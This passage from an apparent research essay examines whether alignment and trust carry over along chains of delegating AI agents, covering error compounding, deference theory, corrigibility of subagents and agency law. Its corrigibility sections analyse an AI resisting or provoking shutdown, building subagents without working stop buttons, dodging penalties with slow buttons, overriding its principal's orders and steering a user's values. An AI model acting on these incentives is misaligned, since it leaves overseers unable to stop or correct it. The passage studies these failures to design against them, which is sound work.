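1. Given any set of options, A considers "let B choose" at least as good as each of them.
2. If H learned what A believes and values and still strictly preferred some option to letting B choose, then by the theorem A would have to prefer that option too. A does not, so neither would H.
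3. This is true whatever A turns out to believe and value, so H should already be willing to let B choose.

Willingness to leave *every* decision to another agent is therefore transitive under the theorem's assumptions, with "let B choose" counting as one of the spliced options. But the premises are so strong that few real chains will meet them.

Most delegation covers particular tasks, and the argument fails for these. Extending one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples shows this. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability. H cares only about the average number of dollars, which is −$12.50, so H would leave the box shut and get nothing. A can first find out one amount that is *not* in the box, but A values money by its square root, so a gain of $225 counts as 15 and a loss of $400 counts as −20. A opens the box if the average of the remaining amounts is positive on this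 scale.

If H leaves the decision to A, H gains about $23 on average, so delegating is worthwhile despite the difference in values. (Herrmann and colleagues also have H pay A $50 and conclude that delegating still pays, but the outcomes they list then average slightly below zero.)

Now suppose that finding out the extra amount is a nuisance for A, which subtracts 0.5 on A's own scale. This lowers the value A expects from deciding for itself from 2.92 to 2.42. B values money exactly as A does but can't look for the extra amount, and would always open the box. A values that at 2.5, so it passes the decision to B. H now loses $12.50 on average. H was right to rely on A, and A was right by its own standards to rely on B, but H would have done better to leave the box shut.

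H's and A's values for money have a correlation of 0.99 over the five possible outcomes, including an unopened box. This match is close enough to keep H's loss small compared with the $625 difference between the best and worst amounts, which is the kind of guarantee that STARC distances give, but it doesn't ensure that H gains from delegating. H should therefore ask whom A will pass the work to before deciding whether to use A, or forbid A to pass it on.

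### Preferences that refer to their owner

An AI with an exact copy of H's preferences can still be misaligned with H, because some preferences refer to whoever has them. H may want "to be safe". If a developer copies that preference word for word into A, A will want *A* to be safe, and a copy in B would make B want *B* to be safe. Everyone in the chain has the same preference in one sense, but each wants a different outcome.

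Suppose a rescue boat has one place left and either H or B can take it. H prefers the outcome in which H gets the place, and B, which has a perfect copy of H's values, prefers the outcome in which B gets it. Sourbut and colleagues define everyone's utilities over the same set of outcomes, so on their measure H and B have opposite preferences and an alignment of 0. B would match H exactly if it wanted *H* to get the place, although only H would express that preference as "I want to be safe."

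A's values only have to be translated from "I" to "H" once. If A wants H to be safe, a copy of that preference in B is still about H. But if A's preference is "I want my principal to be safe", the copy in B is about A, because A is B's principal. Intent alignment has the same structure. "I want to do what my principal wants" makes A serve H but makes B serve A, so running A and B on the same model doesn't ensure that both serve H. B would have to aim at what *H* wants, which is a way of deferring to a person rather than copying anyone's values.

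## How an intermediary's mistakes about the human reach its subagents

An AI that defers to a person has to act on what it believes that person wants, and the belief may be wrong. Under a belief-relative definition, the AI is still aligned if it does what it believes its principal wants. Christiano's definition also allows for honest mistakes, but it is about the AI's motives, while the belief-relative definition is only about whether the AI's behaviour matches its beliefs.

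Suppose H wants to have dinner at a vegetarian restaurant. A believes H wants Italian food and asks B to book "the usual place", meaning the Italian restaurant on the corner. B thinks A means the steakhouse that appears most often in H's calendar, and books a table there. Both agents are perfectly aligned in the belief-relative sense, because A did what it believed H wanted and B did what it believed A wanted, but B booked a restaurant that neither H nor A wanted.

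### Where the mistake enters

As the shopping trip showed, A can be wrong about H and B can be wrong about A. If A wrongly thinks that H still eats meat, A needs new information about H. Rewording its request to B won't help, because any wording would be based on the same false belief. If A instead knows that H is a vegetarian but asks B for "somewhere with plenty of greenery on the plate", B might pick a restaurant with a garden. A could prevent this by writing more clearly, or B could prevent it by asking A what it meant. Neither would need to contact H.

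A can also fail to pass on something it knows. It might write only "book a table for six at eight", and B could understand every word but still be wrong about what A wants and book a steakhouse. If H had told A to avoid meat, this would be constraint loss, which researchers have begun to measure in multi-agent systems.

Different checks catch these mistakes. Someone who compared the booking with A's message would notice the garden restaurant but not the omission, because a steakhouse fits the message. Comparing the booking with everything A knows would reveal the omission but not A's own mistake about H. Only comparing it with H's wishes can reveal all three.

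### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose there are only two restaurants, and each AI correctly identifies what its principal wants with probability 0.9, independently of the other. B books the restaurant H wants if both AIs are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are wrong, since the errors then cancel (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The probability that B books the right restaurant is therefore 0.82.

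For longer chains, let *p*ₙ be the probability that the *n*th AI has the right restaurant in mind. The next AI will be right if it correctly reads a right order or misreads a wrong one:

*p*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9*p*ₙ + 0.1(1 − *p*ₙ) = 0.5 + 0.8(*p*ₙ − 0.5)

Each link therefore keeps 80% of the chain's advantage over a coin toss. H knows which restaurant H wants, so the probability starts at 1 and falls to (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 after *n* links.

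Errors cancel less often when there are more options, because a second mistake is unlikely to lead back to the right option. The table compares a choice between two restaurants with a choice among ten, assuming an AI that makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones.

| Links | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
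| 10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Every AI in these chains is perfectly aligned with its principal in the belief-relative sense, but with ten links and two options, the last AI does little better than chance at choosing the option the human wants.

In practice, the errors of A and B are often correlated. Suppose H, who is British, writes "03/04" in a booking request and means 3 April. A reads this the American way, as 4 March, and copies "03/04" into its handoff. If B reads dates the British way, it misunderstands A and books the right day. If A and B run on the same model, B will probably read the date as A did, so it will understand A correctly and book the wrong day. Shared habits make B better at understanding A, but they also make B less likely to cancel A's error by misreading the handoff.

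Using more subagents reduces only the errors they make in understanding A. Suppose A understands H with probability 0.9, gives the same order to five subagents, and follows the majority. If each subagent independently understands the order with probability 0.9, the majority is right about the order 99% of the time, but the chain is right about H only 89% of the time. More subagents cannot raise the second figure above 90%, because their votes don't correct A's mistakes about H.

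### When the subagent knows the human better

These figures assume that B learns about H only through A. But suppose A tells B to book a steakhouse, and B has to search H's email for a free evening. B may find out from emails A hasn't read that H has given up meat.

B could follow the order and book the steakhouse, serve the order's purpose by booking a vegetarian restaurant instead, or tell A what it has found and wait for a reply.

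If B books the steakhouse, the chain is a clearer counterexample to transitivity than the earlier mix-up. A does what it believes H wants and B does what it believes A wants, but B knows that H doesn't want that booking.

Whether A really wants the steakhouse booked depends on what "want" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano treats spelling out "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem, and what A wants needs spelling out too. It could be A's instruction (what it told B to do), its aim (what it hoped to achieve with the instruction) or its informed want (what it would want B to do if it also knew what B knows).

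| B's policy | A's instruction | A's aim | A's informed want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the steakhouse | Aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Book a vegetarian restaurant | Not aligned | Aligned | Aligned if A would make the same change |
| Tell A and wait | Aligned only if A's instructions allow it | Aligned if there is still time to book | Aligned if A would rather decide for itself |

A's aim can differ from what A would want if it knew what B knows. Suppose A planned the dinner to celebrate H's promotion, and B discovers from the emails that a colleague got the job instead. To serve A's aim of celebrating the promotion, B would look for a festive restaurant, but an informed A would probably want B to drop the plan. One could reply that A's real aim was to please H, but then B must decide which of A's aims to serve.

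Under the informed reading, B can still do what H wants when A is wrong about H. Suppose, as in the earlier argument, that A's service to H wholly determines what A wants from B. If A learned what H wants, A would want B to do that. By doing what A would want if informed, B therefore does what H wants. This requires B, instead of A, to be right about H, and B must also be right about how A would respond to the information.

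### The case against overriding A

The informed reading requires B to guess what A would want, and B can guess wrong when A knows something it doesn't, for example that H chose the steakhouse for a guest and that it has a good vegetarian menu. If B overrides A whenever it thinks it knows better, it is hard to direct, even if it means well.

Overrides are also wrong more often than B's opinions in general. Suppose there are two restaurants, A picks the right one 90% of the time, and B's opinion about H is right 95% of the time, independently of A. If B always follows its own opinion, the chain's success rate rises from 90% to 95%. But B overrides A only when they disagree, which happens 14% of the time, and about 32% of those overrides replace the right choice with the wrong one.

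If B is right only 80% of the time but thinks it is right 95% of the time, it will override as readily as a B that really is right 95% of the time. About 69% of its overrides will be mistakes, and the chain's success rate will fall to 80%. A can't tell these two versions of B apart by how confident they sound.

Repeating the order may not help either, because if B is sure that A misunderstands H, it can take the repetition as further evidence of the misunderstanding. B can then justify whatever it thinks best as "what A would want if it knew what I know". This can also disrupt the work of other subagents, since one of them may be arranging taxis to the steakhouse while B books a table across town.

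Telling A avoids most of these problems, because A can combine B's findings with what it already knows. But it takes time, and Christiano notes that an aligned AI may misjudge when an interruption is acceptable and so fail to ask a question it should have asked. Some subagents can only return a summary at the end, so A can't reply before B acts. In that case, B could choose a booking that A can cancel, then explain the problem in its summary.

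It is therefore usually better for B to use the informed reading to decide what to tell A than to override A's order. But if A has ordered a dish H is seriously allergic to, for example, and doesn't answer B's warning, changing the order is clearly better than following it.

### What it takes to defer completely

Whether B should go by its own view of H or by A's is a question about deference, which epistemologists have studied in detail. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's opinions, rather than your own, settle any decision you face. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

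An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt the expert's opinions, whatever you learn they are. This is impossible if the expert is modest, meaning it isn't certain that its opinions are the expert ones. Once you learn which opinions are the expert's, you are certain of something the modest expert is not, so you disagree with it about at least that.

A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that fact too. This resembles the informed reading of "want". Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too permissive. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, you consider them equally likely, and the expert is always 80% confident of the false one. If the expert learned that its opinions were the expert ones, it could work out the truth, and you would agree with it. So you satisfy New Reflection, but you would lose every even-money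 bet you let the expert choose for you. New Reflection takes no account of what the expert thinks now, just as a B that serves only an imaginary, better-informed A may ignore what the real A says.

Dorst and colleagues' own principle is *total trust*. H totally trusts A if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

E_H(*X* | E_A(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here E_A(*X*) is A's estimate of *X*, and the left-hand side is H's estimate of *X* after learning that A's estimate is at least *t*. For example, if H learns that A expects the dinner to cost at least $200, H must also expect it to cost at least $200. Dorst and colleagues prove that H totally trusts A exactly when H would leave every decision to A's opinions, provided the choices serve H's values. Total trust is also equivalent to H expecting A's estimates to be at least as accurate as H's own on a very broad class of accuracy measures.

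The principle has to cover every quantity, because trusting A on every yes-or-no question is not enough. In one of their examples, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is true. A person deferring to an expert trusts the expert about the probability of every proposition, including conditional probabilities. Every opinion the expert might hold favours the bet, but the person expects to lose 0.26 by taking it.

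### Whether deference is transitive

Dorst and colleagues study one person deferring to one expert. A lemma in their appendix is labelled "Transitivity", but it is about which possibilities the experts rule out. The earlier argument about letting B choose also works for total trust, though. If H totally trusts A and is certain that A totally trusts B, H knows that A considers "let B choose" at least as good as any other option. H accepts A's judgement, so H totally trusts B too. Here A doesn't have to be certain of its own beliefs.

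H's certainty is essential. Suppose a clock has stopped at twelve, and the only thing anyone is unsure about is the time. A knows that it is noon, so A would currently leave any decision to the clock. H totally trusts A, and A totally trusts the clock, but H doesn't know the time and shouldn't rely on the clock. Similarly, A may be right to accept B's answer because A knows it is correct this time, but that gives H no reason to rely on B in general.

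Most real deference is also limited to certain questions. As Dorst and colleagues point out, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) distinguishes total trust about a single quantity from total trust about all quantities.

Trust about a single question isn't transitive, even if H is certain that A trusts B about it. Suppose H and A both consider rain 50% likely. H can trust A's estimate because it matches H's own. A believes that B is an excellent forecaster, but H believes that B is always wrong. H then trusts A about rain and A trusts B, but H doesn't trust B. Transitivity fails because the result of letting B choose depends on B's forecast as well as on the rain, so H would also have to trust A's judgement of forecasters.

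Limited deference can be reasonable even when H would disagree with A's individual choices. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, H thinks rain is 50% likely and that A is far too cautious. H expects A to be 60% confident of rain if it is going to rain and 40% confident if it isn't. Whatever the price of a bet that pays $1 if it rains, H does at least as well by letting A decide whether to take it. But if H then hears that A is 60% confident, H becomes certain of rain and would pay 90 cents for a bet that A would refuse. B can be in a similar position when it receives an order, because the order is evidence about what A has seen, and B may draw a better conclusion from it than A did.

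### Trust in computer security

Computer-security researchers asked whether trust is transitive long before AI agents delegated to one another. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to accounts of trust in which someone you trust can add to your trust assumptions without your consent or even your knowledge. They argue that proofs that trust is transitive typically rely on implausible logical assumptions, and that some notions people confuse with trust are transitive.

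*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob honestly recommends Carol, but Carol has been giving him excellent service because she wants to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was right to trust Carol with his own car but wrong to treat her service to him as evidence of how she would treat Alice. A's good experience of B can mislead H in the same way if B cares about what A wants but not what H wants.

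Christianson contrasts trust with reliance, which *is* transitive. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Trust also involves accepting a risk, which Alice can sometimes avoid. Suppose Bob certifies that some software is secure and relies on Carol to run the tests. If the tests are public and Alice can run them herself, she doesn't have to trust Bob or Carol. Likewise, a person who can check a subagent's code relies on the subagent to write it but doesn't have to trust the subagent.

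If trust were automatically transitive, such risks would be hard to control. Bob could decide to trust someone Alice regards as an attacker, and Alice would then trust the attacker too, perhaps without finding out until it was too late.

Some philosophers view transitive trust more favourably. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* suggests that trust is transitive when it functions as it ought to. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* treats transitivity as part of a demanding ideal that only a few communities, which tend to be small, live up to. A chain of AI agents would have difficulty meeting even the condition under which total trust is transitive, because H often doesn't know that B exists and so can't be certain that A trusts it.

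## Chains in which every AI refers back to the human

In the chains discussed so far, B usually defers only to A. The case for transitivity is strongest when every AI in the chain defers to H. An AI is corrigible if it helps its principal correct, redirect and shut it down. If A is corrigible, it has a reason to make sure that B also defers to H.

### Why errors might shrink along a chain

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an agent will normally prefer to build other agents that share its own preferences. If A has a distorted version of H's preferences and builds B, B will have the distortion too, and may add another when it builds a third AI. If A is corrigible, it instead prefers to build agents that share *H's* preferences, even though its own copy of them is imperfect. A only needs to know that H would rather the copy get better than worse, which is true however rough the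 copy is.

Suppose H asks A to free up space on the family's shared drive. A thinks H doesn't need files more than five years old, but H needs some old tax records. If A only cared about acting on its own beliefs about what H wants, it would tell B to delete everything older than five years. A corrigible A would add that the five-year rule is a guess about what H wants and ask B to look for signs that it's wrong.

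Some made-up numbers show what this could do for a long chain. Let *e* be the distance between an AI's picture of H's preferences and the real ones. Suppose A starts with an error of 0.4 and each handoff adds up to 0.1. If every AI copies the one above it, the errors can grow to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on. If each AI also removes half of the error it inherits, the worst case becomes

*e*ₙ₊₁ = 0.5*e*ₙ + 0.1

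and the errors are 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, approaching 0.2. They approach 0.2 from any starting point, so even a perfect A ends up with imperfect descendants, but adding more links hardly makes things worse.

But a mistake about H shrinks only when someone learns more about H, as in the restaurant booking. To halve the mistake, B has to ask H, read something H wrote, or receive a correction from H.

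Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", a wide range of starting points that all lead to the same place. Developers would then only need to get an AI's values close enough to human values for it to be corrigible, and later corrections would fix the remaining errors. He compares a series of AIs that design their own successors to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

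Getting close enough to corrigibility may be fairly easy, because an AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. But Christiano calls this picture a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would still make it less corrigible, and an AI that has *learned* to be corrigible may have learned it unreliably.

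Applied to a delegation chain, the argument looks like this:

1. A is trying to do what H wants.
2. H wants every AI that works on the task to answer to H, and A knows this.
3. Therefore, A wants B to try to do what H wants.
4. B is trying to do what A wants.
5. Therefore, B is trying to do what H wants.

This supplies the extra premise that the *de dicto* conclusion needs. A can be wrong about the tax records as long as it is right about one thing that is easy to know. But B serves H only while A wants it to, and only if A remembers to mention H.

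### Whose corrections B accepts

Christiano's term "the overseer" is clear enough with one human and one AI, but in a delegation chain, B's overseer could be A or H.

If B's overseer is A, the argument still works, but with A in H's place. B will want any AI it starts to share A's preferences, and the errors that shrink further down the chain are errors about A. A's own mistake about old files remains, and each correction from A makes its subagents follow the five-year rule more faithfully. Errors about H shrink along the whole chain only if "the overseer" means H at every link.

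This arrangement assumes one human at the top. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that an AI whose job is to enforce an agreement between two parties can't be corrigible to either of them. A reply suggested making it corrigible to some kind of court, which leaves open how to set up the court. A similar problem arises if B is a booking agent that serves both H's assistant and a neighbour's. If H could redirect B at will, the neighbour could not rely on it.

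### When H stops A

Suppose A tells B to delete old files and then turns to another job. H notices that the tax records are disappearing and stops A, but B is still running.

If B accepts correction only from A, stopping A removes B's only source of correction. B keeps deleting because that is the last thing it knows A wanted. Neither AI has resisted its principal, since A stopped as soon as H told it to and B is following A's order. Even if B does what A *would* want if A were better informed, it will keep deleting until it learns that H has intervened.

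| What happens | B answers only to A | B answers to H |
|---|---|---|
| H stops A, and nobody tells B | B keeps deleting | B keeps deleting |
| H tells B to stop | B looks to A, which can't reply | B stops |
| H tells B to stop, but A is still running and tells it to continue | B continues | B stops |
| H is away, and A tells B to stop | B stops | B stops if H has left A in charge |

The top row shows that giving B the right aim isn't enough. H may not know that B exists, so something has to carry H's order to every agent working on the task.

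A programmer could make B halt whenever A halts. That would save the remaining tax records without requiring B to have any attitude toward H. But it would also stop useful work whenever A crashed, and it wouldn't help if A misunderstood H and kept running. A could instead tell B to stop just before A shuts down, but H may be shutting A down because it is malfunctioning, and a malfunctioning A might not send the message.

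Answering to H has drawbacks too. If A runs twenty subagents and they all bring their questions to H, H might as well do the job alone, and H often knows less than A about what each subagent is doing. A sensible compromise is for B to take its tasks and most of its questions to A, accept an order to stop from either A or H, and follow H when the two disagree. B then needs a way to tell whether an order came directly from H or was only reported by A, because otherwise A could overrule H by misquoting H.

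### Why obedience to shutdown doesn't spread by itself

The idea that an AI's subagents must be corrigible too goes back at least to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper with the same title as Christiano's later essay. They hold that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are also corrigible. They then consider an agent with a shutdown button and list five requirements for its utility function. It should make the agent:

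- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it or cause anyone else to press it
- build subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands"
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They knew of no solution that met all five.

An example shows why subagents need a requirement of their own. Suppose A scores 10 for completing its work if nobody presses the button, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%, but A can give up one point of its work score to lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows A's average score.

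| Reward for shutting down | A leaves the button alone | A makes a press less likely | A makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

A does best by resisting shutdown if the reward is too low and by provoking it if the reward is too high. A reward of 10 makes A indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to try to influence the decision. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions of these results.

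Suppose A builds B, and giving B a working stop button reduces A's work score by half a point. A's reward for shutting down depends only on whether A shuts down. A averages 9.75 with the button and 10 without it, so it leaves the button out. Indifference makes A willing to stop but gives it no reason to make B willing to stop.

Soares and colleagues were not satisfied with the obvious remedy, which is to penalize an agent for building agents without stop buttons. An agent that would gain from a forbidden result has a reason to look for ways of getting it that the penalty doesn't cover, such as giving B a button that takes a week to work. They would rather build an agent that never had the incentive.

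Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory article on the same approach, describes the hope that an AI will approve of its own shutdown code, add that code if it is missing, and preserve the behaviour in any subagents it builds. Whether it does so depends on how its goal defines shutdown. A has a reason to make B stoppable if it wants *the work* to stop when H presses the button, but not if it only wants its own program to stop.

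A newer method, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), scores each action by how much it would achieve if the AI could refuse changes to its goal without effort or penalty, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Effort spent on preventing a change therefore only lowers the AI's score. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes to their goals. The basic method rewards accepting changes only to the AI itself, so a developer would have to extend it to cover subagents.

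### What Nayebi proves about agents that create others

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes the requirement on subagents in a formal definition and calls it "corrigible progeny". He first proves that an agent which simply maximises a single total reward can't meet all five requirements in every environment where it can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, and cause disasters that its reward counts as mildly good.

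His alternative gives the agent five separate scores, listed here in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights differ enough that a gain in the task score can't make up for a loss in the safety scores.

Nayebi then considers a game with several rounds. In each round, the assistant can switch itself off, act at once, or propose an action and wait for the human to approve it. The available actions include starting a new agent. The assistant counts as corrigible only if every agent it starts meets the safety conditions in all later rounds. This requirement is itself one of the safety conditions, so they apply to a chain of any depth.

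The theorem for this game allows for errors in the agent's scores and in its planning. It limits the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible:

Pr(failure) ≤ *ε* × *C*Δ × *C*T

Here *ε* measures the errors, *C*Δ is smaller when the safety scores have larger margins, and *C*T grows with the number of rounds.

Nayebi defines the action of starting an agent so that the new agent inherits its parent's five scores, which makes B corrigible for the same reason as A. The theorem therefore doesn't show that A would *choose* to make B corrigible. Unlike a copied wish to do "what my principal wants", the copied scores still refer to H, because the deference score rewards waiting for the human and the game has only one human.

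His assumptions are hard to meet in a delegation chain:

- **Every agent can wait for H's approval.** The best policy in the simpler one-round game is to wait whenever waiting is possible. If B had to do so before every action, H would lose most of the benefit of delegating.
- **H is vigilant.** Nayebi's separate guarantee that the human benefits assumes that H refuses any action whose expected result is worse than shutting down. H would need to understand what B is proposing, perhaps several links down. Without such assumptions, he shows, an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good.
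- **The agent cares very little about the future.** Each round counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before, and the theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than a threshold. The threshold is 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by its largest possible score. Working through the margins shows that this sum must be more than five times the threshold. That is possible only if *γ* is below 1/11.

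With *γ* that low, *C*T is more than 16,000 for a game of five rounds, so the errors have to be tiny for the limit to be informative. The formula gives only an upper limit, and actual failures could be much rarer, but it offers little reassurance about agents that work for hours. Nayebi says that his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

He also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites B's scores. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Some agents can still be easy to check, and Nayebi proves that checking any agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. A could therefore test whether B stays corrigible for the length of an errand, but no test can determine, for every possible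 B, whether it will always stay corrigible.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

In Nayebi's framework, corrigibility takes priority over the task. Max Harms goes further in *0. CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), proposing to train an AI with corrigibility as its only ultimate goal. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it. That reason disappears if the AI only wants its principal to be able to correct it, and it would still work on a cure if its principal asked it to.

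Christiano expects corrigibility to follow from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences, since people prefer an AI they can correct. Harms thinks developers shouldn't count on this and should aim at corrigibility directly. But he also expected that developers could recover from narrowly missing it, because an almost corrigible AI should help people fix its remaining flaws.

Harms separates the people whose corrections an AI accepts from its *users*, whom it helps because it has instructions to do so. This suggests that B could treat A as a user, working on A's requests within limits that H sets, while H keeps the authority to correct B. A chain of such AIs would be aligned with H by design, and B's alignment with H would not depend on A's.

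A drawback of the proposal is that such an AI leaves ethics largely to the person in charge. Harms accepts that it would build a bioweapon if its principal insisted after repeated warnings. He also warns that many corrigible agents acting at once could cause a disaster that no single agent directly caused. In a chain, this could happen if H approved each subagent's task separately without considering their combined effect.

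### Whether the basin exists

In 2025, Harms withdrew the metaphor of a basin. He still favours making corrigibility the only goal, but he came to think that the metaphor confuses closeness in corrigibility with closeness in design. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible and still have very different designs, so going from "nearly corrigible" to "fully corrigible" might mean building an almost entirely new mind. A small change in design can also make a big difference to behaviour. In a delegation chain, the design can change greatly at any handoff where B runs on a different model from A.

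Harms also found that his proposed formula for empowering the principal would reward an AI for ruining the world, and for becoming incorrigible to do so. As far as he knew, no reader of his work had noticed this.

He credits much of his change of mind to Jeremy Gillen, who sets out his objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find and still not know how the ship will hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can train away every fault they see in an AI, but some faults may appear only after it has done research for years and redesigned parts of itself. Training against a visible fault may also hide it without removing its cause. The AI's willingness to help doesn't solve this, because the AI too can only guess how it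 will change.

A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI notices a problem as it develops and reports it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed this was possible but thought most such changes would happen too quickly. Another commenter replied that people often lose their religious faith gradually and have doubts long before they leave. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy.

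Gillen's objection is most serious for AIs that design their own successors, which is also the case Christiano had in mind. In today's chains, A usually writes instructions for a model that its developers have already trained and tested. H can often see that files are missing and correct the next handoff. Such correction can work well for ordinary errands even if the objection holds for AIs that redesign themselves. It works less well for faults that H can't see, such as a subagent that would ignore a stop order but hasn't yet been given one.

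### Which version of H the chain should serve

Even if every AI in a chain answers to H, H can change, and an AI may cause the change. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet helping an ageing billionaire write his will. The valet can influence the will just by choosing which family photographs to put on top of the pile. If the billionaire is going senile, it is also unclear whether the valet should serve him as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he now imagines he was.

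In the comments, Wei Dai turned this into an objection to the basin of attraction. Suppose an AI with a biased understanding of moral philosophy honestly offers to explain the arguments for and against some value, answers every question truthfully, and convinces its user of something false. If corrigibility means answering to the *original* user, there is no basin, because nothing pushes the AI back towards the user's earlier beliefs. If it means answering to the *current* user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing what the user believes.

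In a chain, H is a weaker check on A if A can change H's mind. Suppose A persuades H that old records are never worth keeping. B, which answers to H, asks whether to delete the tax files, and H says yes because of what A said. If B followed H's earlier preferences instead, it would keep the files, but it would also ignore any good reasons H might have for changing their mind. B could at least point out that H's answer contradicts the original instructions.

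Christiano replied that an AI should definitely answer to the current user. He said it should influence the user's values only in ways the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than after ordinary reflection. He wasn't hoping for an AI that would rule out moral error. Dai wasn't either, and asked only for an AI as competent at moral questions as at science or persuasion. He worried that small errors about how people want to be influenced could compound, and that many people have only a vague idea of how they want to be influenced, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the choice. Christiano agreed that these were open problems that corrigibility doesn't solve, but considered them less urgent.

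Christiano also suggested a way to detect manipulation. The user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, tell it to stop if the answer is unwelcome, and keep asking related questions. He thought an AI that passes is either corrigible or maintaining an elaborate set of lies, with nothing in between. Armstrong objected that it is easy to mislead people with true answers. A more basic problem with subagents is that H can't question B without some way to talk to it.

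Dai returned to the subject in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). Christiano had argued that a corrigible AI will move closer to what its overseer wants, but the overseer may want the wrong things. People can give too much weight to an ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs, or prefer advisers who flatter them. To conclude that a corrigible AI is safe, we would also have to assume that people's values correct themselves over time. If they do, Dai argued, an AI that tries to learn human values directly might benefit from the same tendency, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

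This objection applies more to relying on H than to transitivity, because B can be trying to do what H wants even if H wants the wrong thing. One commenter argued that corrigibility keeps mistakes reversible, whereas an AI that has learned the wrong values may lock them in. Dai doubted this, because people who dislike hearing that they are wrong can lock in their own mistakes even with a perfectly corrigible AI. He added that developers might at least be able to inspect an AI's learned values and notice a problem.

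## Whom a subagent serves in agency law and in developers' rules

People can set a rule for whether B should answer to A or to H, although the answer doesn't follow from any definition of alignment. Lawyers did this long ago for human agents, and AI developers now write comparable rules for their models. Such a rule can give B a duty towards H, but B may still not care about H or know what H wants.

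### Agency law

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate further without permission. Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often consult, contains a modern American version. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. A has actual authority if A reasonably believes, based on what H has communicated to A, that H wants A to appoint a subagent. A has apparent authority if H's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that A may act for H.

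Once A has properly appointed B, B is an agent of both A and H and owes loyalty to each. A is also responsible to H for B's conduct. Agency law therefore makes "is an agent of" transitive, but only for work that A agreed to do for H. If H's lawyer has a colleague search the property records for H's house purchase, the colleague is H's agent too, but the accountant who does the lawyer's own taxes is not.

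Most of the premises that the transitivity argument needed have a counterpart in these rules:

| Missing premise | Legal rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A is right about H | A must reasonably believe that H wishes the action (2.01) | A reasonable belief can be false |
| B is right about A | The same rule, with A as the principal | B can reasonably misread A |
| A's service to H wholly determines what A wants from B | A must be loyal to H and not use H's property for A's own purposes (8.01, 8.05) | A can break the duty |
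| H is content that B should do it | A needs authority to appoint B (3.15) | Apparent authority can outlast H's consent |
| B aims at H's wishes as such | B is H's agent too, and owes H loyalty (3.15, 8.01) | B can do its duty without caring about H |

Apparent authority leaves the largest gap. Suppose H tells a typing agency that A may hire its staff, then withdraws that permission but tells only A. If A hires a typist anyway, the appointment can still be valid, because the agency had no way of knowing that H had changed their mind.

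Section 3.15 doesn't rank A's orders against H's, but under the other rules H's orders usually prevail. A must obey H's lawful instructions, so A has no actual authority to order B to do something H has forbidden. B's authority also ends when B should reasonably conclude that H would no longer agree to the action (section 3.09).

This answers the case in which A tells B to book a steakhouse and B learns from H's emails that H has given up meat. If the emails are clear enough, B loses its authority to book the steakhouse, but it doesn't gain authority to book a vegetarian restaurant, since nobody has asked it to. The lawful course is for B to tell A or H and wait. The problems with overriding A, discussed earlier, support the same course.

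The law doesn't solve the problem of subagent B, which keeps deleting files after H has stopped A. When a principal withdraws an agent's authority, the withdrawal takes effect only once the agent has notice of it (3.10), so somebody still has to tell B.

The Restatement defines a subagent as a person, so its rules do not legally bind B, but AI developers can copy them.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

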